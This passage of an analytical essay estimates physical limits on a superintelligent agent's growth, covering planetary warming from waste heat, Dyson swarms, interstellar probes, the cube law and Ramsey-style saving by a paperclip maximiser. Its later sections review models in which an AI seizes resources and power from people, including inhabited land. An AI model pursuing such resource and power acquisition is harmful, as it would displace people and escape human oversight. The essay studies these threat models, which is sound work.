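Balbi and Lingam treat 6 K of warming as a danger level because one set of ecological models suggests that rapid warming of this size could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At around 42 K of warming, Earth could begin to lose its water. At 85 K, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water.

They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after its industrial growth begins. Their simple formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out how warming changes the atmosphere. For the United States and western Europe, it gives 0.36 K, while a detailed climate simulation of the same case gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. These errors matter little to the timing, because even a tenfold mistake in waste heat shifts the date by only the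 time energy use takes to double 3.3 times.

An agent that did not care about living things could let Earth get much hotter. By accepting 85 K of warming instead of 6 K, it could use about 21 times as much energy. If its energy use doubled every 1.2 years, it would go from the lower limit to the higher one in a little over five years.

The agent could also cool the planet with reflective particles or sunshades in space, two options that Balbi and Lingam mention. But a sunshade offsets waste heat only by blocking sunlight. At today's temperature, Earth radiates about 121,000 TW, so even if a sunshade blocked all sunlight, machines could release no more than that without warming the planet.

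Solar power adds less heat than fusion. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise stay in its fuel, whereas a solar panel mostly absorbs light that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Only the light that the ground would have reflected adds heat. On ground that reflects 30% of sunlight, perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30% of the energy they absorb.

Real panels turn only part of the light they collect into electricity, which narrows the gap. Binder's film produces 40 watts from 200 watts of sunlight. If the ground would have reflected 60 of those 200 watts, a black film adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts. Covering all the world's land with the film would warm Earth by about 5 K, though film over ground that is already dark would contribute less.

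### Whether fuel would run out

Fusion fuel is so plentiful that heat would limit its use long before it ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At today's rate of energy use, it would last about 25 billion years.

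If energy use grows at a steady rate r, however, the time to exhaust a resource is

t = k/r

where k increases only with the logarithm of the size of the resource. The deuterium would last about 680 years at 3% growth and about 147 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of electricity demand from data centres.

The deuterium dates leave out the waste-heat limit. At 15% growth, machines would release about 600,000 times as much heat in the last year before the fuel ran out as Earth absorbs from sunlight in a year. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, Earth would then be hotter than the surface of the Sun. If the agent instead stopped increasing its energy use at 6 K of warming, the deuterium would last almost 50 million years.

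Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the heat limit separately. Their "Kelvin limit" is the point where Earth's surface reaches 373 K, the boiling point of water, which they expect after 67 years of 15% growth. (They start from the temperature Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 15 °C gives 62 years.) A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), objects that people could not live on Earth long before its surface reached 373 K. At the same growth rate, 6 K of warming would take about 42 years (see the table above).

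The 67-year figure is too short as a forecast for today's economy, because it assumes that all energy use starts growing at 15% a year now. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use grew at 15% a year, it would take about 28 years to match the whole world's electricity use today. The calculation better fits a superintelligent agent, which could expand every use of energy at once.

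Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, argues that AI can't cause explosive growth. Computers give off heat when they erase information, and he expects greater efficiency to lead to more computing, so that total energy use keeps rising. He concludes that these limits tighten too fast for explosive growth to happen, but he doesn't calculate how close they are. Thermodynamics would limit how long explosive growth on Earth could last, but wouldn't prevent it from starting. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would take about 24 years to warm Earth by 6 K, and output would by then be about 520 times as large.

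### Whether capital can replace matter and energy

Economists have argued about such limits since the 1970s. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of collapse from exhausted resources and pollution. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz replied with growth models that included natural resources. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who based his work on thermodynamics, objected that the production function in their models allowed physically impossible outcomes.

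Solow added a flow of resources, R, to the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = K^α R^β L^γ

The three exponents add up to 1. Solow found that a constant population could keep up constant consumption forever with a limited stock of a resource such as oil, provided α is greater than β.

If people build the same number of machines every year, the stock of machines, K, grows in proportion to time t. Output can then stay constant while resource use, R, falls as t to the power −α/β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, resource use falls as 1/t³. The total used over all future years is then finite, so a large enough stock of resources lasts forever. If α and β were equal, resource use would fall only as 1/t, and the total would grow without limit.

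With the same exponents, an economy with ten times as much capital can produce the same output from a thousandth of the resources. Solow recognized the importance of this substitution. He wrote that if output per unit of resources had an upper limit, the only level of consumption that could last forever would be zero.

Stiglitz relied on technology to maintain consumption per person. In his model, technology improves at a rate λ (lambda) and population grows at a rate n. Consumption per person can be maintained if n is less than λ/β, the rate at which technology makes resources go further. When β is 0.1, a 1% improvement in technology each year makes resources go 10% further each year.

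Georgescu-Roegen replied that production must obey the laws of thermodynamics, which limit both substitution and technical progress. Herman Daly, his former student, revived the argument in 1997. He compared the formula to a recipe in which the cook makes a bigger cake by stirring faster in a bigger bowl, without more ingredients. Costanza recalls in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997) that the journal *Ecological Economics* saw Daly's paper as almost a direct challenge and gave Solow and Stiglitz the chance to respond. Stiglitz agreed in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (1997) that wasting resources was a concern but said that Daly had misunderstood the purpose of such models.

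Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. He points out that Solow and Stiglitz used "substitution" for several different changes: replacing oil with solar power, switching to products that need fewer resources, and building machines that save fuel. Their formula has only one kind of capital and one kind of output, so it represents none of these changes directly.

The Cobb-Douglas formula's error matters more the closer an economy is to its physical limits. Germain (2019), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, compared the formula with two production functions that respect those limits, one of them a CES function. Over the medium term, the growth paths were similar in shape and size. But Germain found the Cobb-Douglas formula accurate only where physical limits have little effect, and for energy this is often not the case.

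The early growth of a superintelligent agent would largely fit Solow and Stiglitz's view. It could replace oil with sunlight and copper with aluminium, and most of the sunlight that reaches Earth would still be available. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly's point matters more at the limits of technology, where λ would be zero and Stiglitz's solution would no longer work. More capital could not make up for the lack of technical progress. Today's best smelters could at most cut their energy use roughly in half, whereas the formula allows ten times as many smelters to make the same aluminium from a thousandth of the energy.

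Daly's argument applies to physical goods, including the machines an agent needs to grow. It does not prove that the value of output must stop rising, because a better book can use the same amount of paper as a worse one.

An agent that relied on sunlight would also avoid Solow's problem of making a limited stock last forever, because sunlight arrives at a steady rate and will continue for billions of years. An economy that had reached the limit could therefore keep producing the same amount each year without finding a substitute for energy. To produce more physical goods, it would need more energy and somewhere else to release the heat. More energy is available in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth.

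## Beyond Earth, where growth must slow

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 19 trillion times the power that people use today. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level, which would take about 1,000 years at 3% annual growth, or 53 years if it doubled every 1.2 years. Sunlight reaches Earth in eight minutes, so distance hardly slows an agent that expands inside the solar system. But the nearest other star is more than four light years away. Once the agent uses all the Sun's light, its growth depends mainly on how fast it can travel.

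### Collectors around the Sun

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable and need impossibly strong material, so most later designs are Dyson swarms of many mirrors and solar cells, each in its own orbit.

A swarm would still have to radiate its waste heat, but from a far larger surface than Earth's. If it caught all the Sun's light at Mercury's distance, each square metre of its outer surface would have to radiate about 9,000 watts, and that surface would settle at around 360 °C. A swarm somewhat beyond the orbit of Mars could radiate the same power at 27 °C but would need about twenty times the area.

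In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how automated machines could build a swarm from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors can be much thinner, and Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The film alone would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

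### Taking planets apart

To take a planet apart, an agent must lift every piece against the gravity of the rest. The total energy required is the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a sphere of uniform density, it is 3GM²/(5R), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. The mass is squared because a heavier planet has more mass to lift and also pulls harder on each kilogram.

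The table starts from Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for Mercury and scales it to other planets.

| Planet | Binding energy (joules) | Energy per kilogram | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.5 MJ | 79 minutes |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10^30 | 7.6 MJ | 3.6 hours |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | 38 MJ | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 | 1,100 MJ | 170 years |

Lifting material off a small planet takes no more energy than refining it chemically. An average kilogram of Mercury takes less energy to lift than the 6.6 MJ needed to turn iron ore into a kilogram of iron. Jupiter would take about 200 times as much energy per kilogram as Mercury, so an agent would have little reason to start there.

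These energies are minimums, and the agent would not have the Sun's full output at the start. Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power launches rock into space, half of the rock is usable, and turning each load into working collectors takes five years. The collectors send a third of the sunlight they receive back to Mercury as power for more mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

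The five-year wait accounts for most of that time. A collector half a millimetre thick gathers enough energy in under three days to lift the material for another. But with a five-year delay, the earlier formula for construction lags gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months for the swarm. If each collector were a tenth as productive, the doubling time would rise to only thirteen and a half months. Armstrong and Sandberg are therefore right that the details of their assumptions matter little, provided the machines can build more of themselves.

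Their calculation sets no limit on waste heat, although they mention that cooling the planet's core could be a problem. If a tenth of the lifting energy turned into heat on Mercury, and the surface could get no hotter than 1,000 K, the planet would need more than 1,300 years to radiate it all. The launched rock could carry some of the heat away. Building only the thin-film swarm would require lifting so little rock that the same limit would add only a few years. An agent could therefore collect most of the Sun's light long before it had finished dismantling the planet.

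### Launching probes

Armstrong and Sandberg then use the swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and whatever else the agent wants. They assume a 30-gram replicator because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a detailed design from 1980.

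Magnetic launchers or lasers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would need fuel only for braking. The last column of the table allows for losses in the swarm and the launchers.

| Braking engine | Speed (% of light speed) | Mass at launch | Bright galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
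| Nuclear fusion | 80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The paper takes its title from the fusion case. Probes without a braking engine would rely on the expansion of the universe, which gradually slows anything that coasts between galaxies.

The energy the plan needs depends heavily on the probes' speed and the efficiency of their engines. A rocket carrying more fuel must also slow that fuel down, so launch mass rises exponentially with speed. With a fission engine, stopping a 30-gram payload requires a launch mass of 31 tonnes from 50% of light speed, 32 million tonnes from 80%, and more than the mass of Jupiter from 99%. If the engine turned only half as much of its fuel into energy as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the 31-tonne probe would weigh about 9,500 tonnes, and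 the launches would use about six days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour.

Dust is the other weak point they name. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe. They estimate that one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey. Survival falls exponentially as dust increases, so with ten times as much dust, only about one in 700 trillion would arrive. An agent could then divide the journey into ten legs and build new probes at each stop, which would bring the odds on each leg back to one in 31.

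Nobody has built a replicator of either 30 grams or 500 tonnes. With the heavier one, the fusion launches would need as much energy as the Sun puts out in 11,400 years. That time is still short compared with flights of millions or billions of years, but an agent with other uses for the energy would have to divert a huge amount of it to the launches.

Another reason for caution is that nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote the paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why this is so if intelligent life is common. They calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light two billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or civilisations may choose not to spread or to stay hidden. But such journeys may also be much harder than the paper assumes.

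### The cube law

Better engineering could solve any of these problems, but it could not keep growth exponential. Suppose the agent spreads in all directions at a steady speed v through evenly scattered stars. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius vt. If each unit of space holds resources ρ (rho), the agent's total is

R = (4/3)π ρ v³ t³

Each year it gains 4πρv³t². Dividing this gain by the total gives the growth rate:

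g = 3/t

The percentage growth rate does not depend on the agent's speed or the density of resources. An agent that travels twice as fast has eight times the resources at every date, but grows at the same percentage rate. This rate falls over time because the agent finds new stars only at the surface of its territory, which grows as the square of time, while the volume it already occupies grows as the cube.

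| Years since departure | Growth rate | Time until resources double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26,000 years |

(In the first decades the formula is only a rough guide, because the agent reaches nearby stars one at a time.)

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch probes straight to distant targets instead of hopping from star to star. This avoids the delay of stopping at each star, but each probe's travel time is still at least its distance divided by its speed, so the cube law still holds. If every new star system took fifty years to develop, the growth curve would start fifty years later.

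The same geometry limits how far rapid growth can extend. Nachtrieb and Smith show that steady growth at a rate g requires the edge of a sphere of radius X to move outward at gX/3. That speed exceeds the speed of light once X, in light years, is greater than 3/g. The limit is 100 light years at 3% growth and only ten at 30%, which contains about a dozen stars. Explosive growth in energy use therefore has to end in the Sun's immediate neighbourhood, even for an agent that travels at almost the speed of light.

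The AK model fails at this point because it assumes that saving can always increase every input. However much it saved, the agent could not use a star that its probes had not reached. Adding resources to the production function, as Solow did, does not restore exponential growth. Machines wear out, and a given flow of resources can maintain only so many of them. Once the agent has that many, its stock of machines can grow only as fast as its flow of resources.

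An agent could get more power for a while by using up its matter faster than stars do. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7%. If the agent could convert 5.7% of the Sun's mass to energy, starting at the Sun's present output and increasing its energy use by 3% a year, the fuel would last about 800 years. We can only guess whether anyone could build such a power station, but even a perfect one would only postpone the slowdown.

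### Across the galaxy and beyond

The stars near the Sun are spread fairly evenly in all directions, but the Milky Way is a disc about 100,000 light years across and only about 1,000 thick. Once the agent's territory is wider than the disc is thick, it can grow only sideways. Its resources then increase with the area of a circle, πv²t², so the growth rate falls to 2/t. After 10,000 years the rate is 0.02% a year, and resources take another 4,100 years to double.

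At the edge of the disc, the agent is about 2.5 million light years from the next large galaxy, Andromeda. Galaxies also come in clusters with large voids between them, so growth would be uneven. Ord estimates that matter starts to look evenly spread at a scale of about 300 million light years. The cube law applies again beyond that distance, but by then an agent travelling at nearly the speed of light would be growing at only 0.000001% a year.

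The expansion of the universe sets the final limit. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together, but the distances to other groups of galaxies are growing, and the growth is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. (Armstrong and Sandberg's total is lower partly because they count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes travel slower than light.)

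An agent travelling at a steady 10% of light speed could get only a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million. To hold that speed, it would have to keep accelerating, because the expansion of the universe would slow it down. A probe that left at half the speed of light and coasted would get about 4 billion light years, half as far as one that kept up its speed, so it could reach only about an eighth as many galaxies.

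The next table uses Ord's figures for the power of starlight at each scale. Its last column gives the minimum time the speed of light allows.

| Source of energy | Watts | Doublings from today's use | Years at 3% growth | Least time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 44 | 1,000 | minutes |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 81 | 1,900 | about 76,000 years |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 111 | 2,600 | 60 billion years for 90% of its galaxies |

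A single star takes the agent about 40% of the way, measured in doublings, to the largest supply of starlight it could ever have. The agent could get that far in decades if Binder's growth rates held, but the rest would take billions of years.

After about 150 billion years, even light could no longer travel from one group of galaxies to the next. The agent's territory would break into isolated parts, and an agent still at home would have only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way.

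The agent has little reason to hurry its expansion, though. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, only one part in five billion of the total. By the cube law, a 1% increase in speed brings 3% more galaxies, which would justify waiting about 150 million years. Rivals would change this calculation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists races for off-world resources among the dangers of rapid AI progress.

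The speed of light and the geometry behind the cube law are about as certain as anything in science. The 16.5-billion-light-year limit is less certain because it assumes that the dark energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion stays constant. Ord calls this the most widely accepted model but not settled science. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the agent could keep reaching more galaxies, but its growth rate would still fall towards zero.

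The share of each galaxy the agent could use depends mainly on engineering. About 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect. A discovery that made either usable would greatly increase the agent's resources, but the agent would still have to travel to them.

### Whether value can keep growing

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* applies similar limits to ordinary economic growth, adapting a calculation from Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit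 in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20.

Energy sets an even tighter limit. An economy growing 2% a year for 8,200 years would double 234 times, but energy use could double only about 81 times before it reached the output of all the stars in the galaxy. The other 153 doublings would have to come from getting more value out of each joule, about 10^46 times as much as today.

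Some readers replied that growth could continue because value can increase without more matter, just as a book can be better without using more paper. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is possible in theory. If people discovered an experience so good that the market valued it at 10^85 dollars, the economy would be large enough if just one person had it.

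But he argues that such a price is hard to take seriously. That experience would be worth 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year. Someone indifferent to risk who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all took the gamble, they would probably all die.

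He also imagines a perfect year in which every second is worth as much as a year of today's world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2% growth would reach that level of value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be about 20 billion times better.

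Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this impossible. He adds that people who understood what makes experiences valuable would probably arrange matter in the best way and approach the limit quickly, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. That point is stronger for a superintelligent agent, which could search for the best arrangement much faster.

An agent could get more computation from the same energy by waiting. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and space gets colder as the universe expands. According to Ord, the temperature would level off at about 10^−30 K after 1.4 trillion years. In theory, a joule could then erase more than 10^30 times as many bits as it can in space today, which is about 100 doublings. Ord warns that real hardware may not work at such temperatures, and other researchers dispute that waiting would help. Even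 if it did, each doubling would take 14 billion years on average.

The reply about value therefore helps only an agent that wants better things rather than more things. If the agent wants more telescopes, computers or living beings, their number cannot grow faster than the cube law allows for long, because each needs some minimum of matter and energy. If it wants better experiences, no known law of physics limits how good they can be.

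## How an agent with one goal would save and spend

Binder's fastest growth rates are for an economy in which nobody consumes anything. A planner who cared about people would not accept that for long, because machines help people only if they eventually make something people enjoy. In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how such a planner should divide output between building and consuming. The same reasoning leads to a very different plan if the planner wants as many telescopes or paperclips as possible.

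### The Ramsey rule

Utility measures how much a planner values a given amount of consumption. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption adds less utility when people already have a lot. They write the value of one extra unit as c^(−γ), where c is yearly consumption and γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility. Doubling consumption halves this value if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

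Suppose the planner consumes one unit less this year, builds machines with it, and consumes the proceeds next year. If the return on investment is r, it gets back 1 + r units. It also divides next year's utility by 1 + ρ, where ρ (rho) is its discount rate. When the plan is the best possible, this swap brings neither gain nor loss:

c₀^(−γ) = c₁^(−γ) × (1 + r)/(1 + ρ)

Here c₀ is this year's consumption and c₁ is next year's. Taking logarithms, and treating all rates as continuously compounded, gives the Ramsey rule for the growth rate of consumption:

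g = (r − ρ)/γ

A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, so consumption grows faster. A higher discount rate makes consumption start higher and grow more slowly. Curvature measures how much the planner dislikes unequal consumption between years. If people will be much richer in ten years, a planner with high curvature prefers to give them more now.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses this rule to allow for consumption. With a return equal to the von Neumann growth rate of 0.59 a year, the rule lowers growth to 0.32, so the economy doubles in about 2.2 years instead of 1.2. A discount rate of 0.10 and a curvature of 1.5 give nearly the same growth rate, (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.33. At a growth rate of 0.32, the planner reinvests 54% of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment, and people consume the rest.

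The result depends on how people feel about inequality over time, which is hard to measure. Binder cites estimates of curvature between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. With that curvature and almost no discounting, the planner would reinvest about 74% of output. He adds that a serious risk of catastrophe could make the discount rate high, since people might not live to enjoy what they saved. The rule also assumes a single planner, which is unrealistic for today's world but fits the agent considered here.

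### A goal that counts every unit equally

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This agent values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so its utility function has zero curvature. The Ramsey rule divides by that curvature, so applying it to this agent means dividing by zero.

The difficulty starts before curvature reaches zero. In an AK economy, where the return stays the same however much capital there is, capital grows at the rate r minus the fraction of capital that the planner spends each year. If capital and spending both grow at the Ramsey rate, that fraction must be

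r − g = [ρ − (1 − γ)r]/γ

The planner can't spend less than nothing, and spending nothing forever achieves nothing. A best plan therefore exists only if

ρ > (1 − γ)r

The table applies this condition to Binder's return of 0.59.

| Curvature | Discount rate needed for a best plan | Growth if the discount rate is 0.01 | Share of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or more | 0.29 | 49% |
| 1.5 | 0 or more | 0.39 | 66% |
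| 1 | above 0 | 0.58 | 98% |
| 0.5 | above 0.295 | no best plan | |
| 0 | above 0.59 | no best plan | |

With zero curvature, an agent that waits T years before turning its capital into paperclips gets e^(rT) paperclips for each unit of capital it has now, and it values them today at e^((r−ρ)T). If ρ is above r, it should make paperclips at once. If ρ is below r, waiting another year is always better, so an agent that always took the better option would never make a paperclip.

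With a return of 0.59, only a very impatient agent would avoid this trap. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) expect advanced civilisations to be patient, because they would have removed most threats to their survival and could slow or pause their own thinking to make a long wait seem short. Impatient civilisations would also be less likely to begin projects that take millions of years. An agent could be destroyed while paused, though, so one facing real danger would still discount the future.

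### Build first, spend last

If there is a fixed end date, the agent has a best plan again. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible in twenty years. Each unit of machines makes 0.59 units of output a year and never wears out. Each unit of output can become either one more unit of machines or one paperclip. A unit of machines built with τ years left can make 0.59τ paperclips, which is more than the one paperclip given up to build it if more than 1.7 years remain. The agent should therefore make only machines for the first 18.3 years and only paperclips after that.

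| Plan | Paperclips per starting unit of machines |
|---|---|
| Make only paperclips from the start | 12 |
| Always divide output equally between machines and paperclips | 364 |
| Make only machines until 1.7 years before the end | 49,000 |

(Real factories could not switch products overnight, so the agent would have to begin the change somewhat earlier.)

Even without an end date set by an outside authority, a superintelligent agent would have a reason to stop investing, because physical limits would lower its return. Once collectors catch all of the Sun's light, the agent's resources grow at a rate of only 3/t after t years of travel. If it had to turn everything into paperclips on a single date, it should do so when this rate falls to its discount rate. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that happens after 300 years. At 0.1%, it takes about 2,000 years for an agent travelling at nearly the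 speed of light, because growth within the galaxy's thin disc has by then slowed to 2/t.

The agent would not need a single date for switching from expansion to paperclip production. If it couldn't store the light of a star it had already surrounded, it would lose nothing by making paperclips with whatever energy its probes and repairs didn't need. Production would then start near home while the agent was still expanding farther out.

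### Whether the agent would take everything

So far the agent has built with unclaimed resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examined whether an agent would also take resources from places it doesn't care about, such as those where people live. They wanted to test the claim that agents with very different goals would all gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

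Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions can use up resources or produce them. When the agent stops, it adds up the value it places on the final state of each region. They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it borrows and produces something extra. Binder's solar film would be a cheap lunch, since it takes 1.2 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

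They prove that if resources from a region the agent is indifferent to would allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, every best strategy takes those resources. This still holds if the agent cares a little about that region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

One paper models the agent in a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, and gives some regions more weight than others. It can burn a bit for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If it leaves two bits unburned in a region with no weight while a useful region still contains a 0, its plan is not the best, because it could burn one of those bits to turn the 0 into a 1. As long as there are enough zeros elsewhere at the start, the agent burns everything in the unweighted region except perhaps one bit. In regions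 it does care about, it sets bits to 1 and burns the rest, so people who wanted some other pattern there would be no better off.

The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find the claim obvious. Their agent knows the result of every action, stands outside the universe it acts on, and has no proper way to deal with rivals of similar strength. It values only the final state, so the idea that it spends last is built into the model.

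A cheap lunch counts only if it borrows resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle, and during rapid growth nothing is idle, because every machine could be making more machines at the best available site. The agent might therefore leave inhabited land alone at first, if clearing it took more work than building in a desert. This would not protect people for long, since an economy that covered 1% of Earth's land and doubled every 1.2 years would need all of it within eight years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that having more energy available in space does not make Earth safe, because an agent can take both. On Earth, that energy includes about 10 MJ of sunlight a day for each square metre of land.

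Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that agents tend to pursue power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The claim is easier to apply to energy and matter, which an agent can measure. It is weaker for goals that need few resources. Bostrom has argued that even an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips might use up vast resources checking its count, but this depends on the agent being willing to use almost any amount of resources to reduce a minute chance of error.

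### Gans's paperclip economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) also accounts for what an agent gives up to take resources. It uses a "jungle economy", a model in which the strong can seize whatever the weak own and nobody needs to trade. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and each person owns some resources. The AI starts with no resources or strength. If it becomes stronger than everyone and always has a use for more resources, it owns everything in the only equilibrium.

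In a fuller version, the AI must spend resources to gain strength. It keeps doing so as long as the next person up the scale owns more than it takes to overpower them. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, with a total of 1, and reaching strength s requires s² in resources. The AI should stop at s = 0.5, where it has taken half of all resources and spent half of those on strength. If strength requires only 0.4s², the AI should go all the way to the top and keep 60% of the world's resources for paperclips. It must also be able to fund each increase in strength along the way, so it needs someone weak enough to rob, persuade or trade with without spending any resources.

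Gans then argues that the AI might decline to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. But such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI faces the same problem with the specialist that people face with it, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It would still use research specialists, because they could not overpower it. It would get its resources by trade, and its existence could not make people worse off.

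Gans names two ways this could fail. First, a superintelligent AI might be better than people at writing a goal that keeps the specialist obedient. He doubts this, because the specialist could never be certain that it had gathered enough power and would hesitate to switch itself off. Second, an AI might be able to learn to gain power without becoming a separate agent with a different goal. He accepts that in this case the earlier result holds again and the AI may take everything.

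That second failure holds almost by definition for the agent considered here, because its copies act as one. Gans's argument is more relevant to the period before such an agent exists, when an AI system might be unable to make a stronger successor that shared its goal. Even then, the argument doesn't rule out danger from people who want power themselves. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans says the greater risk is that a human gives an AI the goal of acquiring power and the AI succeeds.

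In his model, the weak cannot band together against the strong, which makes it too easy for the AI to take everything. The model also fixes the total amount of resources, so the AI can never choose to build on empty land or in space instead of fighting.

### Spending a finite stock

An agent that has reached every galaxy it can has a fixed stock of matter and energy. If the stock earns no return, the Ramsey rule becomes g = −ρ/γ, so spending falls every year. With a discount rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1.5, the agent spends two thirds of 1% of what remains each year. With no discounting, there is again no best plan, because the agent would want to spread the stock evenly over infinitely many years, which would leave nothing to spend in any of them.

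An agent that counts every unit equally should spend the stock immediately if it discounts the future at all. If it doesn't, the date of spending makes no difference unless a joule becomes more useful with time. Some physicists and philosophers have argued that a joule does become more useful with time for an agent that wants to compute.

Computers have to erase information, for instance when they correct errors or reuse memory. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 carries a small amount of disorder, which physicists call entropy. Setting it to 0 removes that disorder from the memory, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum energy for this is

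E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum energy to erase a bit (joules) | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Empty space today | 3 K | 2.9 × 10^−23 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Space in about 270 billion years | 10^−8 K | 9.6 × 10^−32 | 1.0 × 10^31 |
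| Space after 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10^−30 K | 2.6 × 10^−53 | 3.9 × 10^52 |

A reversible computer avoids most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But it still makes occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković concluded that an advanced civilisation might gather its resources and then sleep until space was colder. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason nobody has seen aliens. If waiting brought the full 10^30-fold gain in computation per unit of energy, turning Earth's mass alone into energy in the far future could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

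Sandberg and colleagues recognised the danger of endless waiting, which the paperclip maker also faces, and called it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Here, the agent eventually has no reason to keep waiting, because the expansion of the universe produces a faint radiation that stops space from cooling any further.

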